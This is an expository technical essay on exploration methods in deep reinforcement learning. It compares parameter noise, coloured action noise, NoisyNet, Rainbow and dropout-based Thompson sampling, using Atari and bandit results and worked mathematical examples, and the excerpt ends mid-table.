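| SparseCartpoleSwingup | It swings the pole above a set height | Solved only with parameter noise |
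| SparseMountainCar | The car gets up the hill | Solved only with parameter noise |
| SparseHalfCheetah | The body crosses a distant line | Reward found, but no successful policy |
| SwimmerGather | It reaches targets, some of which carry a penalty | Every version failed |

Agents with action noise never found a reward in SparseCartpoleSwingup or SparseMountainCar, even when the noise was correlated over time. Parameter noise may succeed in SparseMountainCar because a modest change in how the policy responds to velocity can make the car always accelerate in its current direction of travel, which builds up speed. Independent action noise has to push the car the right way repeatedly by chance. In SwimmerGather, the agent must swim and steer towards some objects and away from others, and a random change to the weights is much less likely to produce this behaviour.

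### Why parameter noise beat Bootstrapped DQN on the chain

Plappert and colleagues also compared parameter noise with epsilon-greedy DQN and a 20-head Bootstrapped DQN on the chain. They ran three seeds at each chain length and perturbed the Q-values directly. Epsilon-greedy DQN failed on moderately long chains. Parameter noise solved the task in fewer episodes than Bootstrapped DQN.

They urged caution about this result because the best strategy on the chain is always to go right. Suppose that early in training the Q-values for left and right differ by less than 0.01 in every state. If the noise raises the output for "right" by 0.03 more than the output for "left", the agent goes right in every state, however long the chain is. An equally likely draw sends it left every time. So a single change to the last layer is enough to get the agent to the reward in about half of its episodes.

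No such uniform shift can work if the correct action varies from state to state. Plappert and colleagues expected parameter noise to do worse in that case and wrote that, in general, it "does not guarantee optimal exploration". Their test may also have put Bootstrapped DQN at a disadvantage. They evaluated it by a majority vote of its 20 heads, so most of the heads had to learn the route before the task counted as solved, while parameter noise needed only one network to learn it.

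### Consistent but uninformed

Janz and colleagues proved that independent draws in different states cannot produce deep exploration. This limit doesn't apply to parameter noise, because all states share the same weights and one draw of the noise changes the agent's behaviour in many states together. But how those changes fit together depends on how the network happens to generalise, not on which actions the agent has yet to try.

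Unlike the spread of draws in Thompson sampling, the size of the noise doesn't depend on how much the agent knows. The rule of Plappert and colleagues keeps the average change in behaviour near δ, however many steps the agent has seen. It also measures that change on states from the replay buffer, all of which the agent has already visited. An agent can therefore perturb a choice it has tested thousands of times as strongly as one it has never tested. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning the size of the noise by gradient descent instead.

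*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026), which applies weight noise to language models, cites theoretical work that interprets parameter noise as an approximation to posterior sampling. That interpretation requires the noise distribution to reflect the uncertainty that remains given the data. Noise of equal size on every weight, scaled to a chosen δ, doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

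In *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise*, Karino, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) tested directional noise. Their agent keeps the perturbations from recent episodes, weights each by the reward its episode received, and draws new noise mostly along the directions that led to high reward. On a two-parameter problem that gave no reward unless the parameters were close to the optimum, directional noise alone reached the optimum in only 44 of 100 runs. When every episode received zero reward, all perturbations got equal weight, the noise shrank, and exploration stopped.

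Karino and colleagues fixed this by switching back to equal noise in all directions whenever recent rewards were similar. The combined method solved the problem in all 100 runs and took about 1,250 steps, compared with 4,610 for noise of a fixed size. Past rewards can thus speed up the search once the agent has found some. Until then the noise is undirected, and even afterwards it is directed towards what has already brought rewards, which may be far from what the agent has yet to explore.

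### Correlated action noise as a rival

If parameter noise helps mainly because it persists, slowly changing action noise might be a simpler way to get the same benefit. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method along these lines called generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), which multiplies the features in the policy's last hidden layer by a random matrix and adds the result to the action. This amounts to parameter noise on the output layer alone. The agent can redraw the matrix every n steps instead of once per episode.

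The experiments compared several kinds of noise on four simulated walking and running tasks, with ten runs of a million steps each. All agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for continuous control. The table gives the average returns.

| Exploration | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2,562 | 2,600 | 1,661 | 2,216 |
| Independent action noise | 2,994 | 3,394 | 2,434 | 2,225 |
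| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck action noise | 2,692 | 2,849 | 2,200 | 2,089 |
| Adaptive parameter noise | 2,834 | 3,294 | 1,685 | 2,294 |
| gSDE, one draw per episode | 2,741 | 3,044 | 2,503 | 2,267 |
| gSDE, new draw every 8 steps | 2,850 | 3,459 | 2,646 | 2,341 |

Parameter noise did little better than no noise on Hopper, though it roughly halved the jerkiness of movements compared with independent noise. For gSDE, drawing new noise every 8 steps gave a higher average than drawing it once per episode on all four tasks. Raffin and colleagues explain that an agent that keeps one draw throughout a long episode tries too few variations. Frequent draws ruin exploration on the chain, but these four tasks reward progress at every step, so the agent gains more from trying many small variations than from following one for a long time.

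Smoothness also matters on physical robots because rapid commands can damage the hardware. When Raffin and colleagues used independent noise on a tendon-driven robot neck, they had to stop early because the commands were damaging the tendons. With gSDE, the robot learned in two hours.

Coloured noise is simpler still, because it doesn't depend on the state. A parameter β sets how strongly successive values are correlated. White noise (β = 0) is independent at every step, red noise (β = 2) drifts like a random walk, and pink noise (β = 1) lies in between. *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that pink noise significantly outperformed white and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise across a wide range of tasks, and recommended it as the default. *Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Chiappa, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared pink noise with gSDE and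 with the paper's own method, which also correlates noise across a robot's joints. All three performed about equally on simulated locomotion, except that the paper's own method did better on the most complex body, a humanoid.

The best degree of correlation varies with the task. *Colored Noise in PPO* (Hollenstein, Martius and Piater, 2023) compared values of β on 16 tasks, using an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's data. Noise with β = 0.5 performed best on average, but white noise was best on six tasks and red noise on one. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates why. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise generally took agents to a wider range of states, which helped in Mountain Car but made the one-legged Hopper more likely to fall over.

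Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about noise that is strongly correlated over time. In *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, López, Ernst and colleagues (2026) tested two algorithms on 12 control tasks and found that moderately correlated noise did best on average, while red and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did worst. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) trained simulated robot arms and hands on four sparse-reward tasks, in 6,000 runs, and found that the robots learned as efficiently with red noise as with pink. They suggest that short episodes of 50 to 100 steps favour noise that moves the arm a long way quickly. When noise alone chose the actions, the gripper got as far as 24.5 centimetres from its starting point in an average episode with white noise, and 61.4 centimetres with red.

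The method most similar to parameter noise in that study, gSDE with one draw per episode, learned more slowly than white noise and ended with a lower success rate. Pink and red noise learned faster than white noise overall, but most of the gain came from the easiest task, in which the arm only had to reach a target. No strategy ended with a significantly higher success rate than white noise. The agents also used hindsight replay, which let them learn from failed episodes by treating the outcome they reached as the goal. López and Cruz suspect that strongly correlated noise hindered the agents on the grasping tasks because it can hold the gripper open or shut for long stretches.

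## NoisyNet: letting the agent learn how much noise to use

Fortunato and colleagues developed NoisyNet independently of Plappert and colleagues. Each weight in the noisy layers has its own noise level, which gradient descent adjusts along with the weight. Instead of using epsilon-greedy, the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and all its exploration comes from noise in those Q-values.

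### The noisy linear layer

An ordinary fully connected layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights w and adds a bias b, so its output is y = wx + b. The noisy version is

y = (μ_w + σ_w ⊙ ε_w) x + μ_b + σ_b ⊙ ε_b

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The ε terms are random numbers with mean zero, and the μ and σ terms are learned parameters. Each weight varies around its own μ by an amount that depends on its own σ. This doubles the number of parameters in the layer but adds little computation. In DQN, only the fully connected layers are noisy, and the convolutional layers that process the screen are unchanged.

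The gradient for σ is the gradient for the weight multiplied by ε. Suppose a weight has μ = 0.40 and σ = 0.10, and the draw is ε = 1.5, so the layer uses a weight of 0.55. If the loss rises at a rate of 2 as this weight increases, the gradient is 2 for μ and 3 for σ. With a learning rate of 0.01, μ falls to 0.38 and σ to 0.07. If the draw had moved the weight in a direction that lowered the loss, σ would have grown.

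Because the noise is multiplied by the layer's inputs, it disturbs Q-values more in some states than in others, whereas epsilon-greedy takes random actions at the same rate in every state. If one action's average Q-value is 0.1 higher than another's, and the noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.05, the agent takes the lower-rated action about 2% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it does so about 31% of the time.

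### Independent and factorised noise

Fortunato and colleagues used two kinds of noise. Independent noise requires a separate Gaussian random number for every weight and bias, or pq + q numbers for a layer with p inputs and q outputs. Factorised noise requires only one number per input and one per output, or p + q numbers. The noise on the weight from input i to output j is f(ε_i) f(ε_j), where f(x) is the square root of |x| with the sign of x.

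The first fully connected layer of the standard DQN has 3,136 inputs and 512 outputs, so independent noise would take 1,606,144 random numbers per draw, compared with 3,648 for factorised noise. However, factorised noise is not independent across weights, since all weights from the same input share a factor. Fortunato and colleagues used factorised noise for DQN, which runs on a single thread, and independent noise for A3C, an algorithm that spreads the work over many parallel copies of the agent.

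With factorised noise, every σ in a layer starts at 0.5/√p. For the layer above, that is about 0.009, while the weights start at random values between −0.018 and 0.018. The noise is therefore nearly as large as the weights when training begins.

### A new draw before every action

The training loss for NoisyNet-DQN is the usual squared Bellman error, averaged over stored steps and over the noise:

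L(ζ) = E[ ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′, ε′; ζ⁻) − Q(s, a, ε; ζ) )² ]

Here ζ stands for all the μ and σ parameters, and ζ⁻ for the older copy in the target network. The online network uses one draw of the noise, ε, and the target network uses another, ε′. Fortunato and colleagues kept the two independent to avoid a bias from correlated noise. The same two draws apply to every stored step in a batch. The agent makes a third draw, ε″, to choose an action.

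"Noisy Networks for Exploration" motivates NoisyNet by pointing out that, unlike dithering, a single change to the weights can alter behaviour consistently over many steps. But NoisyNet-DQN draws new noise before every action, so each change lasts only one step. With μ and σ fixed, the agent's choice in a state does not depend on the noise at any earlier step. NoisyNet-DQN therefore explores per state, although the amount of randomness varies between states and the network learns it.

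In the example above, each noise draw has a 31% chance of making the agent take the lower-rated action. If the agent must take that action ten times in a row to reach something new, drawing fresh noise at every step gives it a chance of about 1 in 128,000. With one draw for the whole episode, the chance could be as high as 31%, if the noise shifted the Q-values in the same way in all ten states.

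NoisyNet-A3C keeps its noise for longer, using one draw for each rollout, a short stretch of play after which A3C updates its policy network. It holds the noise fixed because the rewards in a rollout must all come from a single policy for the gradient to be unbiased. Most episodes still last much longer than a rollout. A3C also samples each action from the policy's probabilities, which adds randomness at every step. Fortunato and colleagues removed the bonus that A3C normally adds to keep those probabilities spread out.

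### Training can remove the noise too early

For a single stored step, let the target have mean m′ and variance v′ over the noise, and let the estimate have mean m and variance v. Since the two draws are independent, the expected loss is

(m′ − m)² + v′ + v

The variance of the estimate only adds to the loss. For any target, the loss is lowest when v is zero, so minimising it favours removing noise from every trained Q-value. Fortunato and colleagues noted that the full loss always has a minimum without noise, and that one might therefore expect training to drive σ towards zero.

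*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) describes this tendency as an advantage. The network can learn to ignore the noise at different rates in different parts of the state space, which the paper calls "a form of self-annealing". But in Thompson sampling randomness fades because the agent has gathered evidence, whereas in NoisyNet it can fade because the agent has trained for long enough on the evidence it already has. The loss is an average over stored steps, so its minimum is the same whether each step is in the buffer once or a thousand times. On the chain, an agent that has never found the reward can reach a loss of zero by predicting zero everywhere with no noise. It would then stop exploring without having found the reward.

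Fortunato and colleagues tracked the average absolute value of σ in the last two layers of NoisyNet-DQN on five Atari games, with three seeds each. It fell in all five games in the last layer. In the second-to-last layer, it fell in Pong and Beam Rider but rose in the other three. The pattern differed considerably between games and sometimes between seeds. They concluded that the agent does not necessarily become deterministic and that NoisyNet finds an exploration strategy specific to each problem.

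The first conclusion follows from the measurements, but the second needs more evidence. A rise in σ does not necessarily make behaviour more varied, because noise in the second-to-last layer affects Q-values only through the last one. If the last layer gives a unit little weight, the noise in that unit can grow with almost no effect on the loss. The measurements also don't show how σ related to how much the agent had learned about each state.

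### Uncertainty does not pass backwards

In 2018, Ian Osband, a co-author of the NoisyNet paper, and his colleagues identified a second problem with the same loss. In their two-state example, the agent always moves from state 1 to state 2 and receives no reward, so the two states have the same value, ignoring discounting. Suppose the agent correctly represents its uncertainty about the value of state 2 as a random variable Y with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. The value of state 1 should then have the same mean and standard deviation.

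Now train an estimate X for state 1 on targets drawn from Y, with independent draws on the two sides. By the formula above, the expected loss is

(0.5 − m)² + 0.09 + v

If X has the correct standard deviation of 0.3, the loss is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If X is fixed at 0.5, the loss is only 0.09. Training therefore makes the agent certain about state 1, even though that state's value depends entirely on a state the agent is uncertain about. This happens even if the agent starts with correct beliefs about state 2.

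The result changes if both sides use the same draw. Let Y = 0.5 + 0.3z and X = m + sz, where z is the same standard Gaussian number in both. The expected loss becomes

(0.5 − m)² + (0.3 − s)²

It is now lowest when s is 0.3, so the full uncertainty passes from state 2 to state 1. Bootstrapped DQN has this property because each head has its own target network. NoisyNet lacks it because it uses separate draws to avoid a bias.

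The average can still reflect some of the uncertainty. NoisyNet-DQN takes the maximum over noisy Q-values, which tends to be higher than the maximum of their averages. If two actions both have a mean of 0.5 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the target averages about 0.67. This makes uncertain states look slightly better than they are, which could encourage exploration. But the extra value depends on the noise, not on what the agent knows. It also disappears if the agent picks the best action with one draw of the noise and values it with another, as in NoisyNet-Dueling, the other value-based version that Fortunato and colleagues tested.

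Osband and colleagues acknowledged that their example is simple and may show little more than that the squared loss is the wrong choice here. They suggested training the estimate to match the target's whole distribution instead of its average. Fortunato and colleagues never claimed that NoisyNet represents the agent's beliefs, and wrote that its noise need not converge to anything like a posterior. The lemma therefore does not count against NoisyNet as a source of varied behaviour, but it gives a reason to doubt that the method can explore deeply. NoisyNet also failed on large versions of Deep Sea.

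### Higher scores on Atari

NoisyNet still improved scores on Atari. Fortunato and colleagues added it to DQN, A3C and Dueling, a variant of DQN that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. They tested all three on 57 games with three seeds each, and rescaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 100 is human play.

| Agent | Median without NoisyNet | Median with NoisyNet | Mean without NoisyNet | Mean with NoisyNet |
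|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83 | 123 | 319 | 379 |
| Dueling | 132 | 172 | 524 | 633 |
| A3C, independent noise | 80 | 94 | 293 | 347 |
| A3C, factorised noise | 80 | 99 | 293 | 276 |

The gains were mostly in games with frequent rewards. The Demon Attack score rose from 12,696 to 36,150 with DQN, and the Space Invaders score from 1,158 to 5,909 with Dueling. The two largest increases in points, both with Dueling, are unreliable because scores varied so much across the three runs. The Road Runner score rose from 64,051 to 234,352, with a standard deviation of about 133,000, and the Asteroids score from 2,220 to 86,700, with a standard deviation of about 80,000.

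Results were uneven in games with sparse rewards. NoisyNet-DQN scored 3 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2 for DQN. In Venture, NoisyNet lowered the score from 319 to 97 with DQN and from 1,433 to 815 with Dueling. NoisyNet raised DQN's scores in Solaris, Gravitar and Private Eye. If better long-range exploration were the main reason for the higher medians, one would expect a clearer advantage in these games.

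Fortunato and colleagues did not establish why NoisyNet raises scores. It changes the loss as well as the agent's behaviour, so the improvement might come from easier optimisation, and they called for further analysis to separate the two effects. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, nevertheless attributes the higher scores to better exploration.

A direct test of whether noise during training contributes to NoisyNet's gain would train with noisy weights but act with clean ones, or train clean weights but act with noisy ones. The method of Plappert and colleagues is close to the second, and its final Atari scores were no better overall than those of epsilon-greedy. This is only weak evidence that noise during training accounts for part of NoisyNet's gain, because the method also differs from NoisyNet in how the size of the noise is set and how long each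 draw is kept.

### Noisy layers in Rainbow

Hessel and colleagues' Rainbow agent combines noisy layers with five other improvements to DQN: double DQN, the Dueling network, prioritised replay (which trains more often on surprising steps), multi-step targets (which add up several rewards before using an estimate) and distributional learning. On the same 57 games, Rainbow reached a median of 223% of human performance, compared with 164% for DQN with distributional learning alone, 118% for DQN with noisy layers alone and a published 79% for DQN.

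Hessel and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without noisy layers, the agent used epsilon-greedy, with ε falling to 0.01 within the first 250,000 frames. Its median score was lower than the full agent's, though it did much worse in several games and slightly better in others. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets reduced performance the most, followed by removing distributional learning.

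This ablation shows that noisy layers remain useful in a strong agent, but not why, because it removes the noise from both training and acting at once.

### Against exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses, which add an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states, are the main alternative to randomised networks on Atari. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared four of them with epsilon-greedy and noisy layers, using the same simplified version of Rainbow for all. Two of the bonuses, CTS and PixelCNN, estimate how often the agent has visited similar states. The other two, RND and ICM, reward states for which a network makes large prediction errors.

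The study covered 60 games. The researchers tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge but left the noisy layers at their original settings. The table gives scores for five of the games after 200 million frames.

| Exploration | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Gravitar | Double Dunk | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 780 | 26,039 | 1,999 | 22.3 | 4,172 |
| Noisy layers | 2,435 | 4,340 | 1,338 | −0.2 | 9,719 |
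| CTS | 5,028 | 5,277 | 1,442 | 10.3 | 2,229 |
| PixelCNN | 4,652 | 12,211 | 1,338 | 22.1 | 4,218 |
| RND | 5,199 | 19,422 | 1,246 | 21.9 | 3,232 |
| ICM | 2,796 | 26,364 | 1,333 | 22.3 | 4,936 |

Noisy layers were the only method that clearly improved on epsilon-greedy across the whole set. At 200 million frames, they scored higher than epsilon-greedy in 44 of the 60 games. In the seven games usually classed as hard to explore because of sparse rewards, they scored higher in four and lower in three. In Montezuma's Revenge, they tripled epsilon-greedy's score but reached less than half the score of the best bonus method, and they made no progress after the first 50 million frames.

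Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues offered a reason for these steady results in an earlier workshop version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019). A bonus can distract an agent from the game's own reward, whereas an agent with noisy layers pursues only that reward. This explains why noisy layers do less harm than bonuses in easy games, but not why they beat epsilon-greedy, since an epsilon-greedy agent also pursues only the game's reward.

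The advantage over epsilon-greedy also took time to appear. After 10 million frames, agents with noisy layers were ahead in only 18 of the 60 games. An agent that explored more efficiently from the start would probably have led earlier, although better exploration could also help late in training, once the agent is good enough to reach new parts of a game.

### Do current agents still use noisy layers?

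Some of the strongest recent value-based agents still use noisy layers, alongside another form of exploration. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, updated Rainbow with six newer techniques and trained the agent on a desktop computer in under 12 hours per game. It matched or exceeded human scores in 52 of 60 Atari games. The agent uses epsilon-greedy in addition to its noisy layers for the first 100 million of its 200 million frames.

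Clark and colleagues added the random actions because of games such as Double Dunk, a basketball game that researchers class as easy to explore. Their agent scored 0 there with noisy layers alone and 23 with both methods, so they concluded that noisy layers alone had not explored enough. Other experiments support this conclusion, since NoisyNet-DQN, NoisyNet-Dueling, the original Rainbow and the noisy agent of Ali Taïga and colleagues also ended with Double Dunk scores close to zero. A plausible explanation is that these agents learned to avoid conceding points and then had too little noise left to discover how to score. Epsilon-greedy keeps producing random actions no matter how well the network fits its data.

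Random actions can also directly lower an agent's score. In *Battle Zone* and *Phoenix*, which require precise control, adding epsilon-greedy lowered the scores of Clark and colleagues' agent. When they tested the finished agent on *Phoenix*, making 1% of its actions random cut its score from 330,000 to 194,000. This suggests another reason why noisy layers often beat epsilon-greedy on Atari. The network can learn to suppress the noise where a single wrong move would badly hurt the score, so the agent plays more precisely even if it does not explore any better.

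The combination did not solve the games that need deep exploration. The agent scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and 1 in Venture. Clark and colleagues attribute its difficulty with such games to the lack of an explicit exploration component and suggest adding one.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) introduces Wayfarer, an agent that gets its persistence from learned options instead. Options are skills that the agent follows for many steps at a time, such as crossing a room. Noisy layers add randomness to Wayfarer's estimates when it chooses between single actions and options, but once it has chosen an option, that option's policy selects the actions until the option ends. One noisy choice can therefore commit the agent to a long course of action. On ten especially difficult Atari games, Wayfarer has the best results of any agent that learns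 from a single stream of experience, with its largest gains in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

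## Dropout at decision time

Dropout is a technique for keeping neural networks from memorising their training data. During training, it switches off each unit in a layer with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, and makes a new random choice for every input so that the network can't depend too heavily on any single unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but dropout sampling leaves it on while the agent acts. Each random choice of active units, called a mask, produces a network with slightly different Q-values.

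The method needs neither the extra estimators of Bootstrapped DQN nor the learned noise levels of NoisyNet. There was also a mathematical argument that a random dropout mask is approximately a draw from the agent's beliefs. If that argument were right, any network trained with dropout could do Thompson sampling with almost no extra computation.

### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, made this argument. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights and uses the data to turn it into a posterior. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a large network. Variational inference therefore picks a simpler distribution q and adjusts its parameters to bring it as close to the posterior as possible, by minimising

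−E_q[ log p(data | weights) ] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term rewards weights that explain the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the prior, penalises a q that is far from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that sets random columns of a learned weight matrix to zero, so drawing weights from q is the same as drawing a dropout mask. Estimating the first term with a single mask per observation gives the ordinary dropout training loss. The second term is approximately weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Anyone who trains a network with dropout and weight decay is therefore already doing variational inference, in a model related to Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions.

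The derivation shows that training optimizes toward the best distribution of this form, but not that the best one is close to the posterior. With a fixed dropout rate of 0.5, every candidate q removes half of the units on average, however much data the network has been trained on.

On nearly all of ten standard regression data sets, dropout predicted held-out data better than two rival approximations. However, each data set had a fixed size, and Gal and Ghahramani tuned the model's noise level on validation data. An exploring agent's data set keeps growing, so the spread of its predictions needs to adjust as the agent learns.

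### Faster at first, then a stall

They also tested dropout sampling on a small reinforcement learning task. The agent moves around a two-dimensional world with nine "eyes" pointing in different directions and chooses among five settings of its two motors. It gains reward for reaching red circles and loses reward for reaching green ones. It also earns a little for walking straight and for not looking at walls.

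One agent used epsilon-greedy exploration. The other applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 before every weight layer, drew a new mask before each action and took the action with the highest resulting Q-value. After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent needed 25 batches of training to reach an average reward above 1, and the epsilon-greedy agent needed 175.

This is a sevenfold difference, but it comes from one task with frequent rewards, where an agent can find something worth learning without a long plan. Some of the gap may also reflect how the agents behaved during Gal and Ghahramani's measurements, since an epsilon-greedy agent takes many random actions early in training. The dropout mask changed at every step, so the dropout agent explored per state, as NoisyNet-DQN does.

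After about 1,000 batches, the dropout agent stopped improving. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to the agent still sampling random moves, while the epsilon-greedy agent had by then stopped exploring. Exact Thompson sampling would not have this problem.

Keeping one dropout mask for a whole episode would make the agent's behaviour consistent, but the mask would still not work like an ensemble member. A layer of 512 units has 2^512 possible masks, so the agent will almost never draw the same one twice. Training also draws new masks for every batch. A Bootstrapped DQN head persists across updates, so its high value estimate for a distant state can propagate back to the start state, but no single mask is used for long enough for this to happen.

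### Why the spread cannot shrink

The stall is consistent with what Osband and colleagues proved, that repeating the data does not change the dropout distribution. Dropout training minimises the average loss over the data set plus a penalty on the weights. Repeating every observation changes neither the average nor the dropout rate, so the same weights minimise the loss and the predictions vary as much as before.

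Gal and Ghahramani's theory ties the strength of weight decay to the number of observations, so doubling the data should halve the penalty and change the best weights. A simple case that Osband and colleagues worked out shows why this adjustment doesn't help.

Suppose a linear network estimates the average of some quantity by adding up d weights, θ₁ to θ_d. Dropout keeps each weight in the sum with probability p. By symmetry, all the weights take the same value θ at the minimum. The number of surviving weights has mean dp and variance dp(1 − p), so if the observations average ȳ and the weight penalty has strength λ, the expected loss is, up to a constant,

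(ȳ − dpθ)² + dp(1 − p)θ² + λdθ²

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

θ = ȳ / (1 + p(d − 1) + λ/p)

The network's predictions then have mean μ = dpθ and standard deviation σ = θ√(dp(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other removes θ:

σ/μ = √((1 − p) / (dp))

Osband and colleagues print λ/d instead of λ/p in the formula for θ, but the misprint does not affect the ratio of the spread to the mean prediction. That ratio depends on neither the number of observations nor the weight penalty. With ten units and p at 0.5, the spread is 32% of the mean prediction after either one observation or a million. If λ falls as the data grow, θ rises slightly, so the absolute spread widens instead of narrowing.

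The formula also ties the spread to the size of the prediction. If an action has given no reward so far, ȳ and θ are zero, and the prediction is exactly zero under every mask. A single failure is therefore enough to remove all uncertainty from the agent's estimate for that action. The plain bootstrap has the same defect.

Osband and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, on increasing amounts of data. Its dropout predictions did not converge either, whereas bootstrapped predictions were much more reasonable.

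### A bandit with known means

A two-armed bandit illustrates the drawback of this. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, the other with probability 0.6. Suppose the agent has tried both arms so often that its observed averages are exactly right. It estimates each arm's value with a separate set of ten units, keeps each unit with probability 0.5, and draws the dropout masks for the two sets independently.

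The estimates are then proportional to 0.5 × B₁ and 0.6 × B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of surviving units. The agent picks the worse arm whenever 5B₁ is greater than 6B₂. For example, if six units survive for the worse arm and four for the better one, the agent compares 30 with 24 and picks the worse arm. Across all combinations, the worse arm has the higher estimate with probability 33.2%, and the two tie with probability 5.0%. If the agent breaks ties at random, it picks the worse arm on about 36% of its decisions.

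This percentage never falls, and each wrong choice reduces reward by 0.1 on average, so the agent keeps losing about 36 units of reward per thousand decisions. After 1,000 trials of each arm, exact Thompson sampling would pick the worse arm only about three times in a million.

Osband and colleagues proved that regret grows linearly in this kind of problem for any number of units, any fixed dropout rate and any weight penalty. Their proof relies only on the case where all of the better arm's units drop out at once and the agent picks the worse arm at least half the time. The probability that they all drop out is (1 − p)^d, although the paper prints p^d. For the bandit above, the bound guarantees a loss of at least about 0.05 per thousand decisions, roughly 1/730 of the actual loss. They called the bound very conservative and expected poor performance even with many units.

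A larger network reduces the lasting loss but can create the opposite problem:

| Units per arm | Spread divided by mean | How often the agent picks the worse arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 36% |
| 100 | 10% | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 3% | about 1 in 40,000 |

With 1,000 units, the agent rarely chooses the wrong arm once its averages are right, but its estimates vary just as little at the beginning. Suppose the worse arm has produced a reward three times and the better one twice after five trials of each. Exact Thompson sampling with uniform priors would still choose the better arm 28% of the time. The dropout agent would practically never choose it again, so it would be unlikely to correct its mistake. No fixed dropout rate can give this network's estimates a wide spread after five trials and a narrow one after a thousand.

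Adding 10 to every reward would leave the difference between the arms unchanged, but it would increase the spread of the agent's estimates, and the ten-unit agent would pick the worse arm 41% of the time. A bias term, which dropout leaves alone, could prevent much of this error. The example also assumes that each arm has an independent mask. If both arms shared a mask, the agent would pick the better arm whenever at least one unit survived. In a real Q-network, the actions share hidden units, so their errors partly cancel, and the network could make mistakes more or less often than in this example.

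### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accepted in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed dropout rate is a problem, because a network can then remove its uncertainty only by setting its weights to zero, which prevents it from fitting the data. They proposed learning the rate by gradient descent, and credited discussions with Ian Osband for leading to the work.

Their objective comes from the same variational argument. For N observations, a layer with K units and a probability q of dropping each unit, it is

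average loss + (1/N) × [ weight penalty − K · H(q) ]

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the entropy of a random on–off switch, and is highest at q = 0.5. The entropy term therefore pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5, while fitting the data pushes it towards zero. The entropy term is divided by N, so its influence fades as data accumulate. Duplicating the data set now matters because it doubles N.

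The remaining difficulty is that an ordinary mask contains only zeros and ones, which give no gradient for q. Gal and colleagues replaced each entry with a number between 0 and 1 that shows how far the unit is switched off:

z = sigmoid( [ log(q/(1 − q)) + log(u/(1 − u)) ] / t )

Here u is a uniform random number and t is a small constant called the temperature. With q at 0.2 and t at 0.1, a draw of u = 0.7 gives z ≈ 0.005, which leaves the unit almost fully on, while u = 0.9 gives z ≈ 0.9997, which turns it almost fully off. The result is nearly an ordinary dropout mask, but z changes smoothly with q. This smooth substitute for an on–off variable is called the Concrete distribution, which gives the method its name.

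The learned dropout rate falls with more data, but not always by much. Gal and colleagues fitted a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to noisy points on a straight line. With 10 points, the rates in all layers were close to 0.5. With 10,000, they were still between 0.2 and 0.4, although the predictions had become less uncertain. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero, while the rates in later layers changed relatively little.

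The bandit formula shows how fast the dropout rate would need to fall. For an arm with a mean of 0.5, the posterior's standard deviation after n trials is roughly 1/√n times its mean. To match this ratio, a linear network with d units must drop each unit with probability d/(n + d). With ten units, the rate should be 50% after 10 trials and about 1% after 1,000. The rate must therefore fall at the right speed, although this exact schedule doesn't carry over directly to a deep network, which can also reduce its spread by making its units redundant.

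Gal and colleagues tested a learned dropout rate with an agent that had to balance a pendulum on a cart, using a learned model of how the cart and pendulum move. The dropout rate fell as episodes accumulated. The agent matched the reward of an earlier one with a fixed rate of 0.1, so the advantage of learning the rate was that nobody had to choose it.

### Mushrooms and slot machines

The best evidence that a learned dropout rate improves decisions comes from *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Collier and Urdiales Llorens, 2018). Collier and Urdiales Llorens worked at the marketing software company HubSpot and wanted to make choices such as when to email someone to be most likely to get a response. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent sees some information before each choice.

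They tested the method on two artificial tasks. One, the casino task, has 32 slot machines, each with a binary identification number. A machine pays out 70% of the time if its number contains an even count of ones, and 30% of the time otherwise. The agent sees one machine's number and can either play that machine or decline it, but if it declines, it must play a machine chosen at random. It should therefore accept every machine with an even count of ones and decline the rest. A linear model can't represent this rule, so the agent needs a neural network.

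In the mushroom task, the agent sees a mushroom's features and decides whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom earns a reward of 1, eating a poisonous one earns 0, and leaving a mushroom alone earns 1 half of the time. In both tasks, the agent retrained its network after 128 observations, then after 256, 512 and so on. The table gives the total regret at the end.

| Method | Casino | Mushrooms |
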